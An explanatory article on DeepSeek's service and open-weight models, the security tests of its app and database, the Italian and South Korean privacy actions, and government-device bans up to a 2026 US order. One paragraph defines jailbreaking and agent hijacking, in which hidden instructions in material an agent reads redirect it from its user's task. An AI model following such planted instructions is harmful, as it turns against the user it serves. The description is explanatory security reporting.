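# Government bans on DeepSeek and security tests of its models

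## What DeepSeek offers and where users' data goes

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023. Its chatbot became the top free app in Apple's app store in late January 2025, according to Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek’s privacy policies*. Governments reacted within weeks. Italy and South Korea acted against the app under privacy law, and Australia, Taiwan, several US agencies and some US states barred it from government devices. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a much wider US measure in October 2026, which also covers technology that other companies build with DeepSeek's models.

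The concerns behind these measures are about both data and the models themselves. Whoever runs a chatbot receives what its users type, so the concern about data depends on who runs the DeepSeek model. A model can also be easy to misuse or turn against its own user, wherever it runs.

### The service and the models

The DeepSeek service consists of the chatbot app, website and programming interface (API) that the company runs on its own servers. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Self-hosting means running such a model on machines controlled by the user or a third party rather than the developer.

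DeepSeek (2026) keeps a dated list of its releases. R1, the model that made the company famous, came out on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. A revision, R1-0528, followed on 28 May, and V3.1 on 21 August. DeepSeek released preview versions of V4 on 24 April 2026. It estimated that the larger one, V4 Pro, was roughly three to six months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash*. The finished V4 Pro came out on 13 August.

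DeepSeek soon replaced V4 Pro as its flagship. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which it described as cheaper and better, and from 14 September it redirected every API request for V4 Pro to the new model. API customers had no choice about the switch, but anyone who had downloaded V4 Pro could keep running it. An update of 17 October, V4.1-Flash-1017, was the newest entry on the company's list in November 2026.

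V4.1-Flash is also open-weight. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Future models may not all be open-weight. Under a risk policy published in December 2026, DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights and its own service separately. If a model reaches the global frontier in an area such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the safeguards DeepSeek runs on its servers do not come with the weights, so a self-hosted copy has only the restraint DeepSeek trained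 into it and any filters the new host adds.

Security testers try two attacks in particular on these models. Jailbreaking is wording a request so that a model answers it even though its developer trained it to refuse. Agent hijacking targets AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a browser. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that it follows them instead of doing its user's task.

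### One contract, three routes

Suppose a civil servant pastes a draft contract into a chat window and asks for a summary.

Text that a user enters into DeepSeek's own service goes to Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd., which processes and stores it in China. Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law and regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that no European subsidiary receives the data first and then exports it. The Chinese company is in charge of the data from the moment it collects it, so Chinese law applies to the contract. If the user is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to DeepSeek, though European authorities have little power over a company without a European establishment.

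Users' data can also reach DeepSeek through other companies' products. A software firm can build a contract-summary tool on DeepSeek's API and put its own name on it. A civil servant who uses the tool may then send text to DeepSeek's servers without ever seeing the name "DeepSeek". DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover the tool's users, and DeepSeek leaves it to the developer to tell them what happens to their data.

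The second route is to use a copy of the model hosted by a non-Chinese cloud company. NVIDIA, for instance, lets developers try V4 Pro on its own site and supplies software for running the model elsewhere. The hosting company receives the user's text, and its terms and choice of data centre determine where the text is stored and for how long. DeepSeek receives nothing unless the host passes it on. American hosts are subject to US law, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from them even when it is stored abroad. A ministry in Rome or Seoul that uses an American host therefore has to consider access by the US government instead of the Chinese one.

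On the third route, the agency runs the model on its own server. The server must be large, because V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, which fill about 276 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The contract stays in the building, under the same law that already governed the agency's files. A local copy does not communicate with DeepSeek's servers, as BGR noted of the early models. Christakis likewise concludes that self-hosting removes the flow of data to China, the exposure to Chinese disclosure laws and the dependence on DeepSeek's security.

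That conclusion holds only if the agency downloads the right file and runs it carefully. Christakis cites the security company Protect AI, which found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but did find modified versions, uploaded by others, that could run arbitrary code when loaded, including code that sends the contract elsewhere. A search for R1 on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, turned up more than 1,000 derivatives. Another company, HiddenLayer, noted that even the official configuration requires users to turn on a setting that lets outside code run. An agency can address most of these risks by checking the source of the files and disconnecting the server from the internet.

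### What the privacy policy covers

DeepSeek has been fairly open about storing data in China. In January 2025, BGR quoted a sentence from the company's privacy policy that placed the data on "secure servers" there. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) cited the company's own terms for the same fact on 31 January. Christakis describes the 5 December 2024 version of the policy as not giving the location, which is hard to reconcile with these two reports, since both came out before the next update on 14 February.

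In early 2025 DeepSeek collected typed text, uploaded files and chat history, according to SDPI, Lithuania's data protection authority. Connatser, in *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*, reported that it also collected keystrokes. In the February version of its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2025) also listed IP addresses, device identifiers and cookies, and reserved the right to train its models on what users typed. For European users it based that training on its "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground that does not require consent. It kept users' input for as long as their accounts existed, though they could delete their chat history. It could share any of this data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities if it believed in good faith that this was necessary for any of a range of purposes.

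In the current version, dated 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) states more plainly than before that it will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China. The clause on public authorities remains. DeepSeek has added the training of foundation models to the tasks its corporate group may perform with the data. For European users, it has added account details, location data and cookies to the material it may use to improve its technology. It has also added consent as a possible legal ground. Christakis, writing about the December 2025 version, found that EU users had gained a right to opt out of training, and wondered how any regulator could check that DeepSeek honours it. Even if the civil servant opted out of training, the contract would still be stored in China.

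Other chatbots also collect most of the data on these lists. Michigan Public reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity collect a similar amount, and quoted Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, as saying that every AI chatbot raises data security concerns. The case against DeepSeek's service in particular therefore has to rest on where the data goes and who can access it there.

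### The argument from Chinese law

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a typical form of the argument. DeepSeek's terms place the service under Chinese law, its policy places the data in China, and Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. The Chinese state can therefore get the data without the legal process that a country under the rule of law would require.

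The commentary does not name the laws, but three fit its description. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep secret what they learn of it. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. The authorities must first follow strict approval procedures, but the article does not mention a court. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, also requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support.

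These laws are strong grounds for thinking that the Chinese state *could* obtain the contract, but CSIS gives no instance of it asking DeepSeek for anything of the kind. The passages that Woollacott quotes from the 2026 US order also describe possible harms and not a known case. In them, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that use of the service "may result" in a transfer of sensitive data and that the data "could produce actionable intelligence". The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, since a company that received such a demand would have to keep quiet about it. A claim that DeepSeek *has* handed over users' conversations would need evidence that it did so, but a government can reasonably restrict what its staff use because of the legal power alone.

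China's Foreign Ministry has said that Beijing does not require companies to collect or store data illegally. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek faces South Korean scrutiny over unauthorised data transfers* describes the statement as an indirect response to South Korea's finding that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in Beijing without permission. The statement does not contradict CSIS's argument, because it covers only illegal collection, and a demand under the three statutes would be legal in China.

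### An open database and a leaky app

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone could reach from the internet without a password. They had mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's public subdomains, most of them harmless, before noticing two unusual open ports that led to the database. Fortune (2025) reported the finding on 31 January.

One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's API and details of its internal systems. If the civil servant had used the service that month, a stranger with a browser might have been able to read the contract. An intruder would have had full control of the database and, depending on its configuration, might have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. The researchers say they avoided intrusive queries.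 They told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Wiz does not report whether anyone else had found it first.

The second investigation, by NowSecure, examined the iPhone app. NowSecure is a Chicago firm that screens mobile apps for clients (Krebs on Security, 2025), so it too had a commercial interest. It ran the app on real devices, monitored the traffic and published its findings on 6 February (NowSecure, 2025). The developers had switched off App Transport Security, an iOS safeguard against unencrypted connections, for the whole app. When a user first opened the app, it sent registration and device data over the internet unencrypted, so someone on the network could read or alter the data. The app also used Triple DES, an outdated cipher, with a key written into the app, so anyone who extracts the key can undo the encryption. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from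 a cache on the phone, though an attacker would typically need physical access to the unlocked phone to do this.

NowSecure found that the app sent some data unencrypted, such as language settings, the operating system and an identifier for the installation. NowSecure also warned in its summary that prompts were at risk, but the chat addresses in its own list of the addresses the app contacts begin with "https", so those connections were encrypted. An eavesdropper could have learned a good deal about the civil servant's phone, but NowSecure does not show that one could have read the contract.

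It also traced performance and tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud platform run by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. One of the addresses led to a server in the United States registered to an American telecoms company, so a server's location alone can be misleading. CSIS adds that DeepSeek's web login page contained code linked to China Mobile, a company the US has banned over its ties to the Chinese military. The code is a good reason to inspect the traffic, but it does not establish that any data went to China Mobile.

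NowSecure reported no fix at the time of publication. A week later, the IT office at Canada's University of Waterloo wrote in *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) that it had confirmed the missing transport encryption itself. Apps change quickly, and NowSecure recommends testing every new version, so its results are a poor guide to the app of late 2026. In 2025, NowSecure advised organisations to delete the app and, if they still wanted the model, to host it themselves or get it from a company such as Microsoft.

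## Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea

Italy and South Korea both acted under privacy law, which governs what companies do with personal data, so their measures apply to the DeepSeek service. A hospital in Milan or Seoul that runs an open-weight DeepSeek model on its own server also has privacy duties as the server's operator, and neither regulator's decision changes them.

### The Italian order of 30 January 2025

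On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. It asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what they had used to train the model and, if they had scraped personal data from the web, how they had informed the people concerned, including people who had never used DeepSeek. The companies had 20 days to reply, according to the Garante's press release, *IA* (2025).

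The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their processing of personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that day. Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, told the news agency ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether this "was down to us or not".

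On 30 January the Garante checked for itself and found that the app was gone from both stores but the website still worked. DeepSeek was restricting new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could still log in. The Garante issued its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the same day.

The Garante first considered whether the GDPR applied. Under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR covers a company outside the EU that processes people's data in order to offer them goods or services in the EU, whether or not they pay. The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy. It gave little argument for this, although under recital 23 the fact that a website is accessible in the EU does not by itself show that a company intends to serve people there. The companies' reply was better evidence, because they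 said they had removed the app from Italian stores, which suggests they had offered it there. Two weeks later, DeepSeek also added a clause for European users to its privacy policy, giving a GDPR legal basis for each purpose for which it processed data, as Christakis and Raj (2026) note in *DeepSeek One Year Later*. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the GDPR did not apply.

The Garante then found breaches of seven articles and of the rights in Chapter III:

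| GDPR provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | A legal basis for each use of personal data | The privacy policy did not give the basis for each use |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Clear and complete information for the people concerned | The policy was incomplete and available only in English |
| Chapter III | Rights such as access, correction, deletion and objection | The lack of information affected people's ability to use these rights |
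| Article 27 | A representative in the EU, appointed in writing | The companies had not appointed one |
| Article 31 | Cooperation with the regulator | The companies' reply did not clarify the main points |
| Article 32 | Security appropriate to the risk | The companies stored the data in China |

The Garante could make most of these findings without a technical inspection, by reading the companies' short reply and the privacy policy (which it dated December 2025 instead of December 2024). The findings on missing information and the missing representative are therefore easy to check and hard to dispute.

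The finding on data storage in China is less well supported. Article 32 covers protective measures such as encryption and regular testing, but the Garante did not discuss any of DeepSeek's measures. In a single sentence, it inferred a violation from the data being stored in China, without explaining why storage there would be insecure.

The Garante also did not cite Chapter V of the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, Chapter V does not apply when a company outside the EU collects data directly from users inside it. A transfer requires a sender and a separate recipient, but DeepSeek collects the data itself. Christakis and Raj therefore consider the Garante's choice of Article 32 more precise than an appeal to the transfer rules. However,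 this leaves the Garante's whole objection to storage in China resting on that one sentence about security.

### What a "definitive limitation" forbids

The Garante imposed a "definitive limitation" on processing, meaning one with no end date. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a regulator limit a company's processing temporarily or definitively, up to a complete ban. The Garante adopted the limitation as an urgent measure while it opened an investigation, and reserved the right to decide differently when the investigation ended.

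In practice, DeepSeek can comply with the "limitation" only by ceasing to serve people in Italy. The order bars the companies from processing the personal data of anyone in Italy as part of the DeepSeek service. A chatbot on a company's own servers cannot answer a question without handling at least the user's IP address, and usually also account data and any personal details in the question.

If the companies ignore the order, Article 83(5)(e) of the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and Article 170 of Italy's privacy code allows up to two years in prison. Both penalties are hard to enforce against companies with no office in the EU. The order binds only the two companies, which had 60 days to challenge it in court. It does not require Italian internet providers to block the website, and it does not prohibit anyone in Italy from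 using it.

DeepSeek had removed its app from the Italian app stores a day before the order, so the order could stop only the website and the use of existing accounts.

### Italy since the order

The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj. In July 2026 Stanzione presented the Garante's report on its 2025 work to the Chamber of Deputies. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, a news summary of that report, lists the DeepSeek limitation among the year's measures but mentions no fine, final decision or lifting of the ban.

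DeepSeek has fixed some of the faults the Garante found, but these changes did not end the Italian ban. Its revised privacy policy gives legal bases and explains users' rights. In May 2025, after an interim ruling by the Greek data protection authority, DeepSeek appointed a Vienna firm, Prighter, as its representative in the EU. The next day, the Greek authority closed its inquiry into DeepSeek's lack of a representative.

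A case brought by a different Italian regulator provides good evidence that people in Italy can still use the service. In June 2025 the competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information, or "hallucinate". It closed the case on 16 December, according to Cordone, a lawyer at the Italian firm Portolano Cavallo. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported that the AGCM did so in return for binding commitments from DeepSeek. One was to launch a version of the chatbot for Italy, the company's first for any single country, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

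By 30 April 2026, DeepSeek was showing permanent warnings in Italian below its chat window. The AGCM announced them in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), together with similar commitments from the French company Mistral and the Turkish-run chatbot NOVA AI. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The AGCM made no finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

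The Italian warnings imply that people in Italy can open the chat window. The AGCM also described the measures as covering both websites and apps, which suggests that at least some Italians use the app again. The AGCM has agreed with DeepSeek how the company should inform its Italian users, but as far as the public record shows, the Garante's order still forbids DeepSeek to process those users' data. The AGCM was applying the Consumer Code, and its decision does not lift a ban under the GDPR.

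### South Korea's suspension of downloads

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent the company questions on 31 January, three days after the Garante sent its own. Unlike in Italy, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and acknowledged that its consideration of Korean privacy law had been "somewhat lacking", according to a PIPC press release reported by Fortune (2025).

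The PIPC expected that making the service comply with the law would take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February.

Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* quotes the PIPC as explaining that the suspension restricted only new downloads from the app stores. People who already had the app could continue to use it, and anyone could use the website. People whose app-store accounts were set to another country could still download the app, according to Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* (2025). The PIPC asked users to keep personal information out of their prompts until it had finished its inspection. It decided against a full ban, which it thought "could be controversial before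 its liability is officially determined".

### Prompts sent to Volcano Engine

The PIPC published its findings on 24 April 2025. Nam Seok, who led its investigations, told reporters that DeepSeek had at first sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without getting users' consent or mentioning it in the privacy policy. Three recipients were in China and one was in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

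One of the Chinese companies was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate. It runs Volcengine, the platform to which NowSecure had traced tracking and performance data. AFP's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* (2025) quotes Nam on the PIPC's more serious finding, that DeepSeek had sent Volcano Engine "not only device, network, and app information, but also user inputs in AI prompts". A civil servant in Seoul who pasted a draft contract into the app could have unknowingly shared its text with a second Chinese company.

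DeepSeek told the PIPC that it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to deal with security vulnerabilities and improve the interface and user experience. It added that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance's other operations and would not use the data for marketing. The PIPC replied that none of these purposes required sending whole prompts. The objection is reasonable, since a company can find out why an app crashes or which button people press without reading their prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts on 10 April.

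Radio Free Asia reports that the transfers ran from 15 January to 15 February, when downloads stopped. But existing users kept the app, and DeepSeek did not block the transfers until April, so their prompts may have gone to Volcano Engine for almost eight weeks longer. The PIPC's estimate of about 1.5 million affected users may also overstate the number of individuals. It equals the service's roughly 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days. If the PIPC calculated it that way, it counted each person once for every day they used DeepSeek.

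DeepSeek's violation was failing to tell users that it sent their data abroad or get their consent. Nam pointed out that ChatGPT and other chatbots also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had done so without informing or asking its users, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The PIPC did not report that the Chinese government had obtained any of the data, but it did find that users' prompts went further than DeepSeek had disclosed.

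The inspection also found several smaller problems. DeepSeek used prompts for training and offered no way to opt out until 17 March. It barred children under 14 but did not check users' ages. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and left out details that Korean law requires, such as how the company destroys personal data. The policy also listed users' keystroke patterns among the data DeepSeek collected. The company told the PIPC that it had never collected them anywhere and had written the clause while still designing the service. It has since removed the clause.

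### The remedies and the return of the app

The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine, and publish a privacy policy in Korean. It separately advised DeepSeek to delete any data from children, improve its security, and keep a proper representative in South Korea.

A corrective recommendation is not binding at first, but if the company accepts it within ten days, Korean law treats it as a correction order, and the company must report within 60 days on what it has done. The PIPC also planned at least two follow-up reviews.

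DeepSeek accepted quickly. On 28 April it published a Korean privacy policy that named the four foreign recipients and told users they could refuse the transfers, and the app returned to the Korean stores the same day. An official told Asia Business Daily, in *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, that the PIPC had not yet verified that the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted.

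### Why the outcomes differed

The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, issued a prohibition against DeepSeek after the company denied that Italian regulators had any authority over it. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated and was given a list of corrections to make. The Garante's treatment of ChatGPT suggests that DeepSeek's response, and not just a stricter regulator, explains the difference. The Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and gave users a way to opt out of training. (It later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.) DeepSeek could probably have resolved its case in Italy in a similar way.

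It is less clear why it chose not to. Christakis and Raj point to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, differences in how regulators can hold the company accountable, and commercial incentives. Commercial incentives have the most direct support. According to Asia Business Daily, the PIPC's chair said in March 2025 that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important, whereas the companies had told the Garante that they did not plan to enter the Italian market. Fear of enforcement seems a weaker explanation, because DeepSeek had no local representative in either country when it launched and the GDPR's maximum fines are large. Timing may also have mattered. DeepSeek answered Italy within a day, at the height of its sudden popularity, but had two more weeks before it agreed to the Korean suspension.

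Italy and South Korea took different legal measures, but the immediate effects on users were similar. In both countries the app left the stores, while the website and existing accounts still worked. The Korean inspection later achieved more than the Italian case. It revealed where the prompts were going, stopped the transfers to Volcano Engine, and led to an opt-out from training. The Garante declared the processing unlawful but never got answers to most of its questions.

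### Berlin's report to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. When it did none of these, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms to review such reports but leaves the decision to them. Unlike the Garante, she relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which covers data transfers, so her case was open to the objection that collecting data directly from users is not a transfer. Apple and Google had not removed the app from their German stores by January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

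## Bans on government devices and purchases

A government can ban DeepSeek from its own equipment on the basis of risk alone, because it owns the computers and employs the people who use them. It can enforce the ban by disciplining staff. A privacy regulator, by contrast, has to find that the company broke the law before restricting DeepSeek, and may then struggle to enforce its decision against a company in Hangzhou. A ban on government equipment does not cover private use, so a civil servant who may not open DeepSeek at the office can still use it at home on a personal phone.

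DeepSeek also has less power to end a ban based on its location and the laws it is subject to, because there are no listed faults for it to correct. In South Korea, by contrast, it got its app back into the stores by correcting the faults that the privacy regulator had found.

### Australia, Taiwan and South Korea

On 4 February 2025, Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued Direction 001-2025 under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the federal government's security rules. It binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which include the departments but not bodies such as Australia Post or the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. These entities had to find and remove all DeepSeek products, applications and web services on government systems and mobile devices, prevent new installations, and report back to Home Affairs.

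Foster cited the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data in ways that conflict with Australian law. These reasons apply to the DeepSeek service but not to an open-weight model on a department's own server, which sends DeepSeek no data that China could demand. The word "products" is broad enough to include such a model.

On 31 January 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. Public schools and state-owned companies also had to comply. The ministry applied 2019 rules on products that endanger national cyber security, on the grounds that DeepSeek is a Chinese product and that using it sends data across the border. On 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a complete ban in government agencies. His cabinet also cited possible copyright infringement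 in the training data and ideological bias in the answers, concerns that would remain even if agencies ran the model on their own servers.

South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek separately, without a single government-wide order. On 4 February 2025 the Interior Ministry asked ministries and local governments to be careful with generative AI at work, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Over the next two days the defence, foreign and trade ministries each blocked DeepSeek on their internet-connected computers, and others followed. They were concerned about data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The blocks began more than a week before the PIPC, the privacy regulator, had the app removed from app stores. When the app returned in April, ministries were not obliged to lift their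 blocks.

### US agencies in 2025

In January 2025 the US Navy warned its personnel not to use DeepSeek, citing concerns about the model's origin. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the Navy later explained that the warning reflected existing restrictions on using public generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work. The warning is therefore poor evidence that the Navy had found anything wrong with DeepSeek in particular.

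Other parts of the government did single DeepSeek out. NASA blocked it on 31 January because its servers were outside the United States. The Department of Commerce also blocked it, and the House of Representatives' administrative office told congressional staff that they were not authorised to use it. Each agency made its own decision (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*), so DeepSeek could still be available in one department after another had blocked it.

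The House had treated an American product, Microsoft's Copilot, similarly, banning it in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services the House had not approved. According to TechSpot, the House reversed that decision in September 2025 and announced a Copilot rollout with additional legal and data protections. Microsoft could offer terms that met the House's concern, which would be much harder for DeepSeek while it runs its service from China.

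### Virginia, Texas and New York

On 31 January 2025 Texas became the first state to ban DeepSeek from government-issued devices. Governor Greg Abbott's ban also covered several other Chinese apps, including the social network RedNote. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, followed on 10 February with a ban on state-managed devices and networks, citing surveillance and censorship by a foreign government.

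Virginia's Executive Order 46, which Governor Glenn Youngkin signed on 11 February, bans the DeepSeek app and website on state-issued phones, laptops and other devices. It applies to state contractors as well as employees. The order also covers state-run networks, so an employee can use DeepSeek on a personal phone over mobile data but not over the office Wi-Fi. Youngkin cited jailbreak tests as well as the risk to data.

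Bans on DeepSeek's app and website do little to stop the use of other companies' tools built on its API, and it is unclear whether they cover self-hosted models. The state bans were quick to write and easy to enforce with a network filter, but they depend on the name "DeepSeek" being visible.

### Congress

In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a House bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), Gottheimer said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' sensitive data. His claim went further than the 2026 order, in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote only of what "may" happen to the data.

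A Senate bill, S. 765, had the same aim. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, would have had 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove the "DeepSeek application". The standards would also have covered any successor application or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a firm that High Flyer owns. Like the state bans, the bill focused on products and services from DeepSeek and its owner. It did not clearly cover another company's product that contained a DeepSeek model.

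Neither bill became law in 2025. Congress instead put narrower rules in the annual defence act, which it passed that December. The act's intelligence provisions require the Director of National Intelligence to set standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. A separate section covers the Defense Department. Most civilian agencies still had no common rule.

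### The 2026 exclusion and removal order

DHS's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law grew out of a 2017 DHS directive that barred agencies from using software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

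Under the act, an interagency body called the Federal Acquisition Security Council assesses a supplier and can recommend an order against it. The supplier gets notice and 30 days to argue against the recommendation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, the decision then belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. DeepSeek thus had a right to be heard that it did not have in Australia or Taiwan, though the council did not need to show that the company had broken any law.

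Officials had rarely used this power. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software. It took effect on 11 July, but the director's office did not publish it until September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

The DeepSeek order also came out late. Its release date is 24 July 2026, but DHS made it public on 19 October and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the next day. (Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, also places the order in late July.) For almost three months, software companies could therefore have kept selling civilian agencies tools that those agencies had been ordered to remove.

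Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online government marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's and its affiliates' products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both requirements took effect immediately.

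The order does not apply to civilian agencies' national security systems or to systems for sensitive compartmented information, a category of especially protected intelligence. DeepSeek may still be barred from many of those systems, because the 2018 act and the December 2025 law give other officials authority over them.

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". The agency must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function, and describe any other way to reduce the risk. It can also ask for more time to comply, according to TechSpot. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on these requests.

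The 60 days ended on 22 September if they are counted from 24 July, but run until 19 December if they are counted from publication in the Federal Register. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS does not explain which start date applies. The earlier start date fits the wording better, since the order is dated 24 July, but the deadline would then have passed four weeks before the public knew of the order. That would be harsh on an agency that learned only in October, from a supplier, that one of its tools contained a DeepSeek model.

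Until they have removed everything, agencies "are encouraged" but not required to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, tighten logging and controls on data leaving their systems, and flag unusual activity.

### What contractors must do

The 2018 act also applies to companies that sell to the government. Under contract clauses that federal procurement regulators issued in 2023, a contractor may not supply anything that an applicable order prohibits, or use it in performing the contract. The contractor must make a reasonable inquiry before bidding, check the government's contracting website, SAM.gov, for new orders at least every three months, and pass the same duties on to subcontractors. A contractor that discovers a prohibited product must report it within three business days.

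The ban on *use* matters most for a product like DeepSeek, because a consultant could breach the contract by drafting a report with it, even if the report contains no software. The ban does not affect the contractor's work for other customers, or private businesses and individuals generally, as The Korea Times notes.

Agencies will likely find it harder to locate DeepSeek in their systems than to ban it. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. An agency knows which company sold it a document tool, but it may have to ask that company which model processes the documents. The company may in turn rely on a supplier that can switch models without telling anyone.

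### Which uses of DeepSeek the order covers

The order appears to cover all three routes that a prompt can take, although only DeepSeek's own service sends it the text.

| What a civilian agency uses | Does the order cover it? | Does DeepSeek receive the text? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app, website or API | Yes | Yes |
| A vendor's tool built on DeepSeek's API | Yes, as a third-party product | Yes |
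| A DeepSeek model on an American company's servers | Almost certainly | No, unless the host passes it on |
| A self-hosted DeepSeek model | Very probably | No |
| Another company's retrained version of a DeepSeek model | Probably | No, if an American host or the agency runs it |
| A different model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear | No, if an American host or the agency runs it |

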